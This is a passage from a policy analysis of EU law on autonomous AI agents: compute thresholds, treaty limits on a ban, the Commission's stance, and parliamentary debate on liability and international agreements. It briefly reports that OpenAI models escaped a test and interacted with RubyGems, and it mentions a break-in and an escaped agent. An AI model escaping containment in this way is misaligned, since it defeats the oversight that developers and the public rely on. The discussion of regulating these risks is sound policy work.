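CFG expected highly proficient autonomous agents to emerge as AI companies increased their compute budgets more than fourfold a year. A budget that quadruples every year grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a second threshold would need frequent updates. The report's summary gives no figure for this threshold, but it separately suggests that governments monitor training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

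If the third tier started there, it would cover the coding agent from the earlier comparison, and also the in-house agent if the Act applies to models that companies never sell. It would miss the small agent and most of the Claude models released in 2026. In 2024, compute reasonably identified the next generation of agents, but a third tier written now would work better if models could also qualify through tests of autonomy and generality. Adding this tier would create new duties, so it would need a full amendment.

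### Limits in the EU treaties

Article 114, the single-market provision on which most of the Act rests, can support a ban on a product. In 2004 the Court of Justice upheld an EU ban on selling oral tobacco, partly because countries had adopted different rules. But in 2000 it had annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did not help the single market work.

By analogy, a ban on selling certain agents would be fairly secure against legal challenge, especially if some EU countries were about to pass their own bans. A ban on building an agent that its maker will never sell would be easier to challenge. In its defence, the EU could argue that laboratories in countries without a ban would gain an unfair advantage, and that an escaped agent could spread across borders. The treaties also contain a fallback power for aims that no other article covers, but every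 member government must agree to its use.

Any ban would also have to be proportionate, that is, suitable for its aim and no broader than necessary. A ban on every agent above level 3 would probably fail this test because it would prohibit the meeting-room agent along with the dangerous ones. A rule limited to systems that are autonomous, general and expert would be much easier to defend. The court gives legislators wide discretion on complex technical questions, and they could act before a disaster happened. But they would have to explain why testing, safeguards and recalls were not enough, and a company challenging the ban would surely cite the Commission's assurances that these measures are enough.

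National security is the firmest limit on what EU law could restrict, because the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. An EU ban would almost certainly not stop a defence ministry from commissioning an in-house agent exclusively for military use. An EU rule could therefore keep autonomous systems out of civilian use while governments kept building them for their militaries, unless those governments also agreed to stop by treaty.

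### The Commission's position

The Commission has not asked for any of these changes. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said on 9 October 2026 that Europe was well equipped because the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of very capable models, although The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026) reported that she had warned in August about people losing control of AI.

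In September, journalists asked a Commission spokesperson about a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Soares reports that the spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was a little more open to the idea and said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to pace the technology. Uuk, summarising New York Times reporting, writes that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to increase regulation because doing so could be costly if other countries did not follow.

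In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. The Act therefore did contain a relevant duty, as Virkkunen maintains, but the incident also counts against the Commission because OpenAI did not comply.

### The debate in Parliament

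Two of Parliament's best-known members on AI mainly want the Commission to use the existing law. Uuk notes that Axel Voss, a German conservative from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the necessary powers but lacks political backing, money and expertise. He told Soares that Europe needed clearer rules and fines that deter violations rather than a ban on research.

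Voss went further in a debate on 22 October, proposing compulsory testing before AI systems go on the market and international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a binding "AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China.

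Members disagreed most about liability. The Socialists and Greens want to revive the proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. Benifei argues that a fine under the Act punishes a company without compensating its victims, who may struggle to prove fault when a system made the decision by itself. Commissioner Jozef Síkela answered that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who co-led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said the supporters of more regulation were living on a different planet while European developers fell behind.

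Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. That would fill a gap. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will, as the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares. The directive also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the summer's break-in. A law like van Sparrentak's could make a laboratory pay for what an escaped agent did, without defining how autonomous an agent may be.

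OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework that would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. This autonomy criterion resembles the British bill's test of independent hacking skills, but the framework would make companies liable for harm instead of imposing a criminal ban.

On 12 November, Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation to cover technologies that affect global security. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). It is not binding, and most of it concerns the use of AI in elections, lawmaking and public administration, so the vote is weak evidence that members support limiting AI capabilities. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny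 of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that members also wanted safeguards that would not unnecessarily hamper innovation.

An agreement of that kind would need the United States, which opposes international regulation. Virkkunen has promised to keep trying. The EU has also backed a proposal from Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Monitoring would help enforce a later ban, but the proposal does not include one.

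### Who has asked for a ban based on autonomy

No member of the Commission or Parliament appears to have publicly proposed banning AI systems because of their autonomy. Demands in Brussels for a ban have concerned superintelligence or AI development in general.

The campaign group PauseAI came closest to asking for a capability restriction when it met members of Parliament in February 2026. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked them to support a pause in developing superintelligence and said the Act was not designed for that risk, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. He argued that the EU could exert pressure without American consent because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, told the meeting that momentum was building towards a moratorium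 on AI development. Neither proposed a test of autonomy. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) similarly called on governments in general to ban superintelligence.

The proposals that do use autonomy come from researchers. Aguirre would combine it with generality and intelligence, and Cohen and colleagues would forbid sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Feng and colleagues cite work arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, but they suggest a milder measure themselves. An independent body would certify how autonomously an agent behaves, so that companies could consider this before using it or connecting it to other agents.

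Even Aguirre's organisation has focused on enforcement in the recent European debate. Risto Uuk, who leads its European policy work, said the AI Office's requests for information were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.
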